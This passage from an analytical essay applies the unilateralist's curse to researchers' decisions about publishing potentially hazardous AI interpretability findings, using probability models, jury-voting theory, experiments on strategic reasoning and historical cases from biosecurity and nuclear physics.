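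**One release is enough.** Publication clearly meets this condition, since a second paper on the same finding adds little that a developer needs. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an essay on biological research, warns that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release a dangerous technology irretrievably. The curse also affects reversible actions, but less severely, because someone can stop the harm once it becomes obvious.

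**Everyone is estimating the same value.** This condition is harder to establish. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* quoted a writer called 1a3orn, who thought that interpretability would improve through thousands of small changes to shared software, as cars and guns did. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. James Payor, who thought that researchers published too much, wanted most of the work to stay within small groups. They may disagree about how useful the software would be, which is a question of fact. But even if they agreed on every fact, they might disagree about how bad a six-month acceleration would be. Then the person who publishes has not necessarily made a mistake, and averaging their opinions gives a compromise rather than a better estimate of V*.

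**Their errors are at least partly independent.** If five researchers read the same alarming paper or trust the same expert, their errors will be similar. If their errors were identical, the five would act as one person, and the probability of release would fall from 57.8% to 15.9%. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all five, the probability would be about 41%. A group that thinks alike suffers less from the curse, but nobody will notice if its shared opinion is too optimistic.

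The model also assumes that people act on their own estimates without considering why others might have held back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, emphasises that the formal result depends on this assumption, and that perfectly rational people would allow for the others' opinions even without talking to them. Bostrom and colleagues agree, but doubt that people can usually do this.

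Armstrong also considers whether anyone will check the decision later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should pass it on to the next stage of development, even if the program flags possible side effects and many competitors are running similar searches, because the later stages exist largely to detect such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example. Sending a private draft to colleagues resembles passing on the drug, since somebody can still stop the paper. Once a preprint is public, nobody can withdraw the idea.

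### Four publication decisions

Rival teams with the same finding fit the model best. Interpretability has had at least one close race. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) appeared in September, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) dates Anthropic's paper on a closely related method to October of the same year. If either team had withheld its paper, the other would still have made the approach public within weeks. However, the September paper thanks Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper, for feedback on an earlier version. Rivals who exchange drafts have probably discussed some of the same arguments, so their errors may be partly shared. They also know about each other, unlike many teams in a unilateralist situation.

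There is no sign that either paper was harmful, and a race does not by itself mean that someone is about to make a mistake. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case with higher stakes, in which two laboratories did different experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus and reached the same general conclusion, that it could become transmissible among humans. Neither laboratory could have kept that conclusion secret by itself.

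Co-authors are in a unilateralist situation if any of them can reveal the finding. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference and the details soon become widely known. Any of the three members of the imaginary team could likewise reveal the cheaper design. If V* is −1 and their errors are independent, there is a 40.4% chance that at least one of them wants to reveal it. They have the same data and have talked for months, so their errors are surely correlated. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all three, the probability is about 32%, which is still twice the probability for a single author.

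Whether the co-authors face the curse depends on what they are deciding. If all three must agree before they submit the paper, one optimist cannot publish it alone, but could still describe the idea in a talk, a job interview or a conversation with a friend at an AI company. A team that agrees to withhold a paper therefore needs to agree on what its members may say about it, especially if one of them is about to apply for jobs.

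A discoverer does not face the curse if nobody else can release the result, because N is then 1 and P is the probability that one person makes a mistake. She still has good reason to worry about her own bias and to want a better estimate, but she need not discount that estimate just because other people might be more cautious.

A researcher can rarely be sure that she is the only one able to publish a result. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and Bostrom and colleagues report that he was right. The number of people able to publish also tends to grow. An interpretability researcher who is a year ahead of everyone else may be one of five people able to publish by the time she decides whether to.

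The unilateralist's curse can apply even when only one team has a result, because any one of several journals can publish it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that researchers assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from fragments ordered by mail, and that two leading journals rejected their paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, but if each independently judges whether a paper is too dangerous, and the researchers can keep submitting it elsewhere, the most permissive journal decides whether it is published. Interpretability researchers can publish without any journal's approval by posting a preprint.

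Within a company where one manager makes the final decision on every paper, N is 1, however many people worked on the result. If several managers must all agree, one pessimist can block a good paper, which is the curse in reverse. In both cases, one enthusiastic researcher cannot publish alone, provided nobody leaks the result or takes it to another employer.

Company approval does not remove the curse between companies. If five companies find the same cheaper design and each has its own approval process, each company counts as one decision-maker and N is 5 again. The managers also may not be estimating V* if they review papers for commercial reasons. Bostrom and colleagues note that when people act out of self-interest, their decisions can be bad for everyone simply because their interests differ from the common good. Comparing the managers' estimates would not correct this difference in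 interests.

### Optimism in the published record

A sole discoverer escapes the curse, but the papers that sole discoverers publish are still a biased sample. The following calculation extends the model and does not come from Bostrom and colleagues, who consider several people deciding about the same result.

Suppose 100 unbiased authors each have a different result that nobody else knows, and every result has a V* of −1. Each author has a 15.9% chance of wrongly publishing, so about 16 results come out. Those 16 authors all had errors above +1. For a normal distribution, the average of the errors above +1 is

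φ(1) / (1 − F(1)) = 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 1.5

where φ(1) is the height of the bell curve at 1. The authors who published therefore overestimated their results by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. They thought that publishing was worth about +0.5, when it was worth −1. The 84 who held back were slightly too pessimistic, by an average of 0.3.

The figure depends on how harmful the results are. If V* varies across results with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate among published harmful results is about 1.1. Most of these results are only slightly harmful, so a smaller error was enough to get them published.

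This selection will mislead a doctoral student who reads recent papers to learn what her colleagues consider safe. She sees the decisions of the 16 who published but not those of the 84 who did not, so the field looks more relaxed about risk than it is. If she adopts its apparent standard, her own b may rise. Good results have the opposite problem. If V* were +1 for all 100 results, about 16 would stay private, and the researchers who withheld them would have underestimated V* by 1.5 on average.

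The selection also makes it difficult to measure bias from published papers. An investigator who looked back at harmful papers and found that their authors had greatly overestimated the value of releasing them might conclude that interpretability researchers are biased, but in this example none of them is. To separate bias from selection, the investigator would need estimates that all the authors, including those who withheld their results, recorded before deciding whether to publish. The forecasts proposed earlier would therefore have to cover unpublished results too.

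Limiting the number of people who can publish would not reduce this selection, because each result already has only one author. More accurate judgement would help. If the typical error were half as large, about 2 of the 100 harmful results would be published instead of 16.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

An author who suspects her result is harmful may argue that withholding it is pointless because somebody else will soon find or publish it. This argument is sometimes good, but it can also be the reasoning that causes the curse.

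The argument is good if the people who would cause harm are going to find the result on their own. Suppose first that developers would never discover the cheaper design unless the imaginary team published its remark, and that publishing would bring benefits worth 3 and harms worth 5. V* is then −2. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that developers will soon find the design privately. Publication is then responsible for only a fifth of the harm in expectation, so the expected harm from publishing falls from 5 to 1. Safety researchers outside the companies would still not learn about the design unless the team published it, so the benefit remains 3 and V* becomes +2. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept this argument for the misuse of AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where they expect publication to do less harm if attackers could probably make the discovery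 independently.

But the risk of publishing a result depends on who would find it anyway. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between a few highly skilled bad actors, who probably already know an easily discovered fact, and many unskilled ones, who might never discover it. Publishing the fact could be harmless in the first situation but dangerous in the second. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use it but not to discover it. For the cheaper design, these might be smaller AI companies. An author may be right that the largest companies would find the design anyway, but publishing it could still give everyone else something new.

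A researcher may also misjudge how close others are to the same result. Rotblat at first told nobody about the chain reaction. When the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues in Britain, which started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues say that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His argument was reasonable, but it relied on a guess about a secret programme. Interpretability researchers who argue that a company must already know their result are also guessing about secret work.

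If others are likely to rediscover a dangerous result, that can be a reason to publish a warning. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus enabled it to kill vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. This reason does not apply to the imaginary team's cheaper design, because a developer who finds it independently would not be risking an accident that the paper could prevent.

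The argument is much weaker if the other people are a rival team that might publish. In that case both the harm and the benefit would happen without her. Let q be the probability that a rival soon releases the same result with the same effects. The difference made by the author's own decision is then

(1 − q) × V*

If V* is −2 and q is 0.9, her decision to publish does expected harm of 0.2 instead of 2. Publishing is still harmful in expectation, so the rival has not given her a reason to publish for the common good. Her personal reasons to publish have not shrunk in proportion, because she gets credit for priority only if she publishes first. An author who compares the remaining harm of 0.2 with a job offer may easily decide to publish. She would be acting on her conflict of interest, even if she sincerely believed she was being realistic about her rivals.

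If every team reasons this way, the result gets published because they all expect it to be. When five unbiased teams assess a result with a V* of −1, there is a 42% chance that all five estimate that publication would be harmful. If they followed their estimates, nobody would publish. But if each team assumes that another is about to publish and that its own paper will therefore make no difference, all five may publish a result that none of them wanted released. In the ordinary curse, the most optimistic team decides for everyone, whereas here each team acts on the expectation that a more optimistic one will publish, even if no team's own estimate favors publication.

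*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains the mistake through what it calls the decisive case, in which nobody else would publish the result. An author's decision affects whether the result becomes public only in this case. If the others have the result and have chosen to stay silent, they probably think it is harmful. Suppose good and harmful results are equally common, each of five people has a 75% chance of judging correctly, and each acts on that judgement. If one person thinks the result is good and the other four have held back, the chance that it is good is 1/(1 + 3³), or about 4%, so she should probably not publish either. But silence is evidence only if the others know about the result. If they don't, she is in the same position as a sole discoverer.

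Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore whether other groups will publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Under this rule, no team can use the others as an excuse to publish. But if a rival has announced that its paper will appear on Friday and will not reconsider, a student who withholds hers on Thursday loses the credit and prevents almost no harm. She should at least ask the rival to wait before she assumes that it will publish, because a team worried about the same risk might agree.

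The release of GPT-2 shows how easily the good argument can turn into the bad one. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce misleading text. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, and therefore that partial publication was futile. Their success was evidence that skilled outsiders could build the model. But someone who can build a model may not want to release it, and people without the skill could now use the students' copy. The students could have provided that evidence without publishing their copy.

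The Melbourne academic who commented on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* similarly said of colleagues who might otherwise work on capabilities that "one way or another they're going to publish". This is a reason to recruit them, but it matters little once a result is finished. The imaginary team is deciding whether to release the cheaper design, and withholding it would not turn the team's work into a different paper.

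Once a rival's paper is public, an author no longer has to guess q. She still has to consider what a second paper would add, such as clearer instructions, working code or a larger readership. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that each citation of hazardous information that is already public can seem almost harmless, but together the citations make dangerous technical details easy for anyone to find. If the rival has published only the mechanism, the imaginary team's remark about the cheaper design may still be new. In that case, the team can't claim that someone else has already published the part that matters most.

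## Correcting for the curse by raising one's threshold or deferring to others

An author can correct for the unilateralist's curse by publishing less readily than her own estimate suggests. Bostrom and colleagues generalize this into the principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce how often they act alone by enough to cancel the curse. The principle also covers people who can block something alone, so a manager who can veto a paper should do so less often than her doubts suggest.

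Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle. People can share their information before they decide, adjust their own estimates, or keep their estimates and let the group decide what to do.

Sharing information is the most direct way to correct for the curse. If the imaginary team and a rival have both found the cheaper design, they can exchange reasons, and each may learn of a risk or benefit it had missed. But the team may not know that the rival exists, and it can't ask around without describing the idea it is unsure about releasing. People also often disagree after they have shared everything they can easily explain. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions, but real researchers start from different assumptions.

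### What a result is worth if everyone else has declined

An author can adjust an estimate without communicating with anyone. The author asks what the result is worth if nobody else would publish it, which is the only case in which the author's decision matters. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar adjustment, called bid shading. They bid what the item would be worth if they won, since winning would mean that every rival had valued it less.

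Suppose four teams each have the cheaper design. Results of this kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and each team's estimate has a random error with the same standard deviation. One team estimates V* at +1. Half of the variation among such estimates is error, so a result with an estimate of +1 is worth only +0.5 on average. The team then imagines that the other three have assessed the result and declined to publish. If all four publish only when their estimates are above +1, the other three estimates must have been lower than that. This reduces the expected value from +0.5 to about zero, so publishing just breaks even at an estimate of +1.

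Bostrom and colleagues calculated that this threshold is zero for someone who is the only person able to publish, 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. For a group of four, raising the threshold from zero to 1 reduces the probability that at least one of them releases a result with a V* of −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also increases the probability that all four withhold a good result with a V* of +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

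These thresholds rest on the strong assumptions that everyone knows how many people could publish, how much results vary in value and how large the errors are, that the errors are independent, and that everyone uses the same threshold. For two people, changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers (only the first figure comes from the paper).

| Assumption | Best threshold for two people |
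|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.54 |
| The other person publishes whenever their own estimate is above zero | 0.84 |
| The average result is worth +1 instead of zero | −0.10 |
| Both people make exactly the same error | 0 |

The threshold rises to 0.84 because silence from someone who would publish at the slightest optimism is stronger evidence of harm than silence from someone cautious. It falls to −0.10 if most results do good, as defenders of publication think. The curse still calls for more caution in that world, where a lone author should publish anything she estimates above −1, but the resulting rule is close to simply following her own estimate. An author who applied the paper's threshold of 1 to every interpretability result would therefore withhold too much if the field is mostly beneficial.

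### Why following one's own impression is not stable

Economists have studied a very similar problem in juries. When a conviction has to be unanimous, one vote to acquit frees the defendant, just as one team's paper releases a result. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that jurors who take this into account may often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and that larger juries may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

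Their analysis applies to 15 researchers who all have the same result. The result is equally likely to be good or harmful, and wrongly withholding it would be as bad as wrongly releasing it. Each researcher privately judges which it is, with a 75% chance of being correct, and they all decide whether to release it at the same time, without talking.

Suppose everyone publishes if their impression is favourable. A researcher with a favourable impression then changes the outcome only if the other 14 all had unfavourable impressions. In that case, hers cancels one of theirs, so the odds that the result is harmful are 3¹³ to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, and she should not publish. The others can reason in the same way, so following one's own impression is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own).

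Everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If the other 14 would have stayed silent whatever they thought, their silence is no evidence that the result is harmful. Her own impression still has a 75% chance of being right, so she should publish.

The stable solution lies between the two. A researcher with an unfavourable impression never publishes, and one with a favourable impression publishes with probability x. Each of the others then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75x if the result is good and 1 − 0.25x if it is harmful. A researcher will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, which requires the result to be equally likely to be good or harmful when her decision matters:

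0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)¹⁴ = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)¹⁴

The solution is x ≈ 15%. Each colleague's silence is now only weak evidence of harm, and 14 silences together exactly cancel her favourable impression.

| People able to publish | Probability of publishing on a favourable impression | Harmful paper appears | Good paper stays private | Harmful paper appears if everyone follows their impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
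| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76.3% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 42% | 19% | almost 100% |

With 15 people, this reasoning reduces the probability that a harmful paper appears from 98.7% to about 43%, but the group also withholds a good paper about 18% of the time. Adding more people barely changes the probability that a harmful paper appears and slowly raises the probability that a good one is withheld, the equivalent of a larger jury convicting more innocent defendants.

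Even perfectly rational researchers therefore do badly. The 15 get about 30% of results wrong, whereas any one of them deciding alone would get only 25% wrong, and a majority vote would get less than 2% wrong. Reasoning about the others' silence keeps release from being nearly certain, but it can't recover what they know and have not said. If they can talk, the problem may largely disappear. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds features of real trials that the simpler model leaves out, including communication between jurors, and identifies conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly and unanimity outperforms every other voting rule.

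The balance also depends on the stakes. If a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful withholding, each of the 15 should publish only about 6% of the time when their impression is favourable. A harmful paper then appears 19% of the time, and a good one stays private 52% of the time.

In a note to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues also conclude that it can help to leave a decision partly to chance. They imagine people who each see a green light that is correct 75% of the time, and find that the group does better if its members sometimes ignore it. In practice, researchers don't need to randomize, because their impressions vary in strength. A high threshold has the same effect if only those with the strongest impressions in favor of publishing do so.

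### Whether people reason this way

In some experiments, people behave roughly as the theory predicts. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six a decision like a jury's. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found similar behaviour when participants were not told how reliable their information was, a situation closer to a publication decision. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* also reports such votes in larger juries, but fewer than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

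These votes do not prove that anyone worked out what being decisive would mean. Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that a juror may vote to convict simply to avoid being the one who lets the defendant go. Likewise, a researcher may withhold a result because she does not want to be responsible for publishing it, without drawing any conclusion from other people's silence.

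Esponda and Vespa designed a test that separates the two. A participant votes with two computers on the colour of a ball from a jar of red and blue balls, and wins $2 if the majority is right. The computers can see the ball and both vote red if it is red, but if it is blue, each votes blue only some of the time. The participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. She should therefore always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls in the jar are red.

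After several rounds without feedback, 79% of participants still failed to reason this way. With detailed feedback after every round, 50% failed. But when new participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, only 22% failed. Esponda and Vespa then gave those who succeeded the original version, with the votes hidden, and 79% of them failed. Most people could learn from the votes only when they didn't have to imagine them. Aina, Amelio and Bruett suggest this is partly because people treat hypothetical information as less informative than it is.

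This matters for authors because they have to imagine other people's decisions to adjust for the curse. The hypothetical team would probably become more cautious if three teams told it that they had assessed the cheaper design and declined to publish it, but advice to imagine three such teams might have little effect.

Bidders in company takeovers face the same difficulty. Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015), in *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, had students bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. The company was worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, and a computer playing the seller accepted any bid that at least matched its value. In the easier version, that value was 38, 60, 90, 130 or 240, with equal probability. A buyer who assumes that a company sold for 90 still has the average value of 111.6 expects a bid of 90 to earn about 46, after allowing for the chance of rejection.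 But the seller accepts 90 only if the company is worth 38, 60 or 90, so the bid earns 2.4 on average. The best bid is 60, which earns an average of 5.4.

Students bidding alone made the best bid about 35% of the time and did not improve between the beginning and the end. In a harder version with 100 possible values, about 70% of their bids could be expected to lose money. In nine earlier studies that Casari and colleagues reviewed, bidders kept making the mistake despite practice, payment for good performance and hints. Discussing bids in groups of three helped in the easier version but not in the harder one, because groups tended to adopt the middle proposal instead of the best one. If most members of a team miss the point about being decisive, a member who understands it may not persuade the others.

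Experienced organisations may correct for the curse better than students do. Students bidding in laboratory auctions regularly overpay, but a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues found that firms in federal auctions behaved very rationally. Unlike most authors, those firms could find out whether a decision had turned out well.

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described the underlying mistake in 2005 in their theory of cursed equilibrium, in which people correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The strength of the mistake ranges from 0, for perfect reasoning, to 1. At 1, a researcher may correctly expect her colleagues to stay silent, but she treats their silence as unrelated to the quality of the result and so follows her own impression. If all 15 researchers in the earlier example do this, they again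 release a harmful paper 98.7% of the time.

Raising one's threshold works well only if nearly everyone able to publish does it. If eight of the 15 follow their impressions, at least one of them releases a harmful paper 90% of the time, even if the other seven never publish.

### How bias enters the adjustment

The thresholds correct for random error but not for bias in an author's estimate. Suppose four authors use a threshold of 1, but career incentives give each of them a bias b of +0.5. The probability that at least one of them releases a result with a V* of −1 is then 24%, compared with 8.8% without the bias. The threshold still helps, since the probability would be 77% without it. A threshold of 1.5 would cancel the bias too, but the authors would have to know their own b to choose it.

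Bias can also affect the choice of threshold. An author has to guess how many other people have the result, and she can lower her threshold by persuading herself that nobody else does. If she knows that three rivals work on the same models, she may decide that they haven't noticed the cheaper design, so their silence isn't evidence against publishing, or that they noticed it but understand it less well than she does. Any of these could be true, but she would have trouble checking them. Bostrom and colleagues, citing Cowen and Hanson, also mention that people deceive themselves about how well they allow for their own fallibility.

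### Letting the group decide

In the third way to follow the principle, an author accepts the group's decision to withhold the result but can go on believing that it should be public. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to publish may decide. The others do nothing, so the group makes mistakes only as often as one person would. In their calculations for five people, the rule does almost as well as the more complicated thresholds. But nobody is likely to accept it, and it offers no protection if the tallest person is biased.

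A more acceptable rule is to defer to existing laws, customs and institutions that prevent people from acting alone. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse. The screening had no legal force but may have reduced the curse. Where no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, so that they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. Interpretability researchers could agree on a similar pause for one kind of result, such as the cheaper design, without stopping the rest of their work.

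If people can't organise a vote, each can imagine one and publish only if she expects that most of those able to publish would vote in favour. This works imperfectly because authors often overestimate how many people agree with them, but it still restrains the most optimistic author if she realises that she is unusually optimistic.

It is unclear who should get a vote, whether the vote is real or imagined. Some researchers may have avoided work on efficient architectures because they thought it was dangerous. They can't publish the more efficient design because they never found it, so a vote among those who can publish would exclude them and lean towards release. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms. They also ask whether everyone the decision affects should have a say, and whether someone who intends to ignore the result deserves a vote.

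### The case for dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle looks doubtful when applied to history. Many now-recognised advances came from individuals whose contemporaries opposed them. The 2013 working paper gives the example of Galileo, who under the principle might have had to stop promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because the Church disapproved.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others to the list. It argues that social pressure, loyalty to friends, lost funding and sometimes prison already deter dissenters, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, so people who want to stop a particular action should give specific evidence that it would do harm. This is a good standard when an author's colleagues object to publication only vaguely. It helps less with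 the cheaper design, where the team can describe a specific harm but doesn't know how likely or how large it is.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority so much that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independence. In the 2013 paper, they also suggest that humanity may have been lucky. Many separate successes could still be luck if they all depended on one bet, that science and innovation would turn out well.

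Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether inventions now carry higher stakes than in the past. One thought that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, but that some inventions could now decide humanity's long-term future. Another replied that people in every age could have made the same claim. An interpretability author does not have to settle this argument, because the case for caution depends on whether her own result could do irreversible harm. A paper describing one more circuit of a known type almost certainly could not do such harm.

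The case for dissent is stronger when researchers are deciding what to study. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who learn from one another and finds that a desire to conform generally makes their conclusions worse. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models searchers who each have a clue about where a target is. If five searchers have independent clues, each with a 30% chance of being right, and each follows their own, at least one finds the target 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In this model, sending everyone to the most popular place never does better, and even partial conformity reduces the chance of success.

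The formula has the same form as the one for the unilateralist's curse, but in a search everyone wants at least one success, and failures do little harm. Researchers can therefore "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," as a commenter on the LessWrong post put it, by pursuing unpopular ideas about how a model works while accepting the group's decision about releasing a dangerous idea.

### Whistleblowers and powerful groups

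Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most other people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could also include the public, many of whom might have supported the leak.

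A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse concerns people who share a goal. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the Pentagon Papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence about the common good. The same is true of an AI company's employees if a result shows that the company's model is unsafe. A researcher who wants to publish such a result should give her colleagues' objections less weight than she would if the company had nothing to lose.

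Widening the group is difficult when the information is secret, because outsiders cannot judge a result without learning it. The 2013 working paper suggests imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the information. This may be the best a lone author can do, but she could easily imagine them agreeing with her, so she would have to guard against giving them her own opinions.

Conformity could also help groups that are already powerful. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses who run a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as leaving seems best, so a principle that kept them together would do harm. Large AI companies are not such a cartel, but if they agreed to withhold efficient designs, they could still use the designs themselves while keeping them from smaller rivals. An outsider judging the agreement would need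 to know whether it also barred the companies from using the designs.

### People who already hold back

*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post about the curse, suggests that people's ordinary tendency to conform may already correct for it. If so, deliberately conforming more would overcorrect. This could happen with anxious newcomers to interpretability. Suppose four of them each have a bias b of −1.5 and share a result with a true value V* of +1. All four withhold it 23% of the time if they follow their estimates, and 76% of the time if they also adopt a threshold of 1.

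Bostrom and colleagues think the opposite problem is more likely in modern science, where researchers win prizes for originality and being first. That description fits an established academic better than a newcomer on a forum that rewards caution. Nobody has measured which group is more common among people with potentially dangerous results, so telling every interpretability researcher to raise her threshold by the same amount would be a mistake.

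Armstrong thinks that other institutions besides drug testing keep the curse in check. Markets, for example, encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. An entrepreneur can take the curse as a warning that she will probably fail, but society still benefits if she tries. This kind of protection was missing when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, because governments could not yet regulate pollution effectively. Armstrong argues that the fuel's designer should therefore have been much more careful.

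He would ask large technology companies to be more cautious than small ones, because a large company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it. By the same reasoning, a researcher at a company whose models millions of people use should be more careful about recommending the cheaper design internally than one at a small start-up. Keeping the paper private would not remove that risk.

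Armstrong also describes how researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work against critics. They cited general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge, their institutions' internal reviews, and assessments by other scientists with similar priorities. He considers these reasonable checks on ordinary research, but sees no reason to expect them to work when there is a small chance of a very large disaster.

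## What asking peers can and cannot correct

The imaginary team could show its draft to two colleagues who know the subject, so that five people judge whether to publish the cheaper design. This is consultation, because the authors still make the decision. Pooling opinions reduces random error but not shared bias, as the first example of five researchers showed. If the shared bias is large enough, the group is more likely than a single author to publish something harmful.

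### Five opinions about one harmful result

Suppose again that V* is −1 and that each person's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The five could take a majority vote, with each person voting to publish if their estimate is above zero, or they could publish if the average of their estimates is above zero. The table gives the probability that they publish the harmful result, depending on how large a bias they share.

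| Shared bias b | One author alone | Majority of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| +0.5 | 30.9% | 17% | 13% |
| +1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1.2 | 58% | 65% | 67% |

Without bias, each person wrongly favours publication with probability p = 0.159, and the vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five do so:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 3.1%

Averaging estimates does slightly better than voting, because a vote treats an estimate of −0.1 and an estimate of −4 alike. Bostrom and colleagues found that majority voting in a group of five comes close to the best possible result, and they note that one wild estimate cannot swing the vote. *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message about the curse, estimates that voting halves the losses that remain when everybody raises their threshold, and that sharing the estimates reduces them only a little more.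 Colleagues who dislike putting a number on a risk can therefore answer yes or no.

If all five people share a bias of +0.5, they see the result as half as harmful as it is. Consultation still helps, but much less. As the group grows, its average approaches V* + b, or −0.5, which is too high but still below zero. Twenty people with this bias would publish 1.3% of the time, the same rate as five people with no bias.

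With a bias of +1.2, the average settles at +0.2, on the wrong side of zero, so each extra person makes the mistake more likely. Fifty people averaging their estimates would publish the harmful result 92% of the time. A lone author with the same bias holds back in 42% of cases because her random error happens to be pessimistic enough, but averaging cancels out such errors. Steyvers and Miller (2014) mention the desirability of an outcome as one source of the systematic errors that averaging doesn't remove, and career incentives create this kind of error.

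The turning point is where the bias equals the harm. The five cannot tell which side they are on, because nobody knows b or V*. If they all favour publication, the result may be good or they may share a large bias, and they cannot tell which from their agreement.

Correlated random errors also make consultation less useful. If half of the variance in the errors is common to everyone, perhaps because they all read the same papers, averaging five unbiased estimates leaves a 9.8% chance of wrongful release, compared with 1.3% if the errors were independent. Adding more advisers who share the common error could not bring it below 7.9%. The same correlation also weakens the unilateralist's curse, as the earlier calculation showed.

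Most of the benefit of asking peers comes from the first few. One adviser halves the risk for an unbiased author, from 15.9% to 7.9%. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the researcher Soll says going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50. He adds that a crowd is accurate only if some of its members guess too high and others too low, which requires people with different information and training.

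### How an author can spoil the advice

These calculations assume that the author asks suitable people and gives their answers full weight. Even an honest author may do neither.

A researcher deciding whether to publish chooses her own advisers, and she may well choose people whose judgement she already trusts because it resembles her own. Jaquiery (2021) studied people's tendency to treat agreement as a sign of good advice when they get no feedback, and asked whether this could produce networks like echo chambers. Researchers hardly ever get feedback about publication risk, so agreement may be their main sign that advice is good.

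The researcher also chooses what to ask. If she asks, "Can you see any problem with publishing this?", a busy colleague may quickly say no. Asking how a company that trains models would use the last paragraph gets the colleague to think about the remark on the cheaper design. If she leaves that paragraph out of the draft she shares because she considers it an aside, her colleagues won't assess everything she publishes.

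Once she has the advice, she will probably discount it. Psychologists usually study this by asking people for a number, showing them someone else's number, and letting them revise. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so somebody who puts the distance between two cities at 400 km, hears 500 and settles on 430 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0.5 would usually be best when neither person knows more than the other. Early reviewers put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, and a later meta-analysis put it at 0.39, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones. Even an adviser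 who sounds like an expert therefore counts for slightly less than the person's own first guess.

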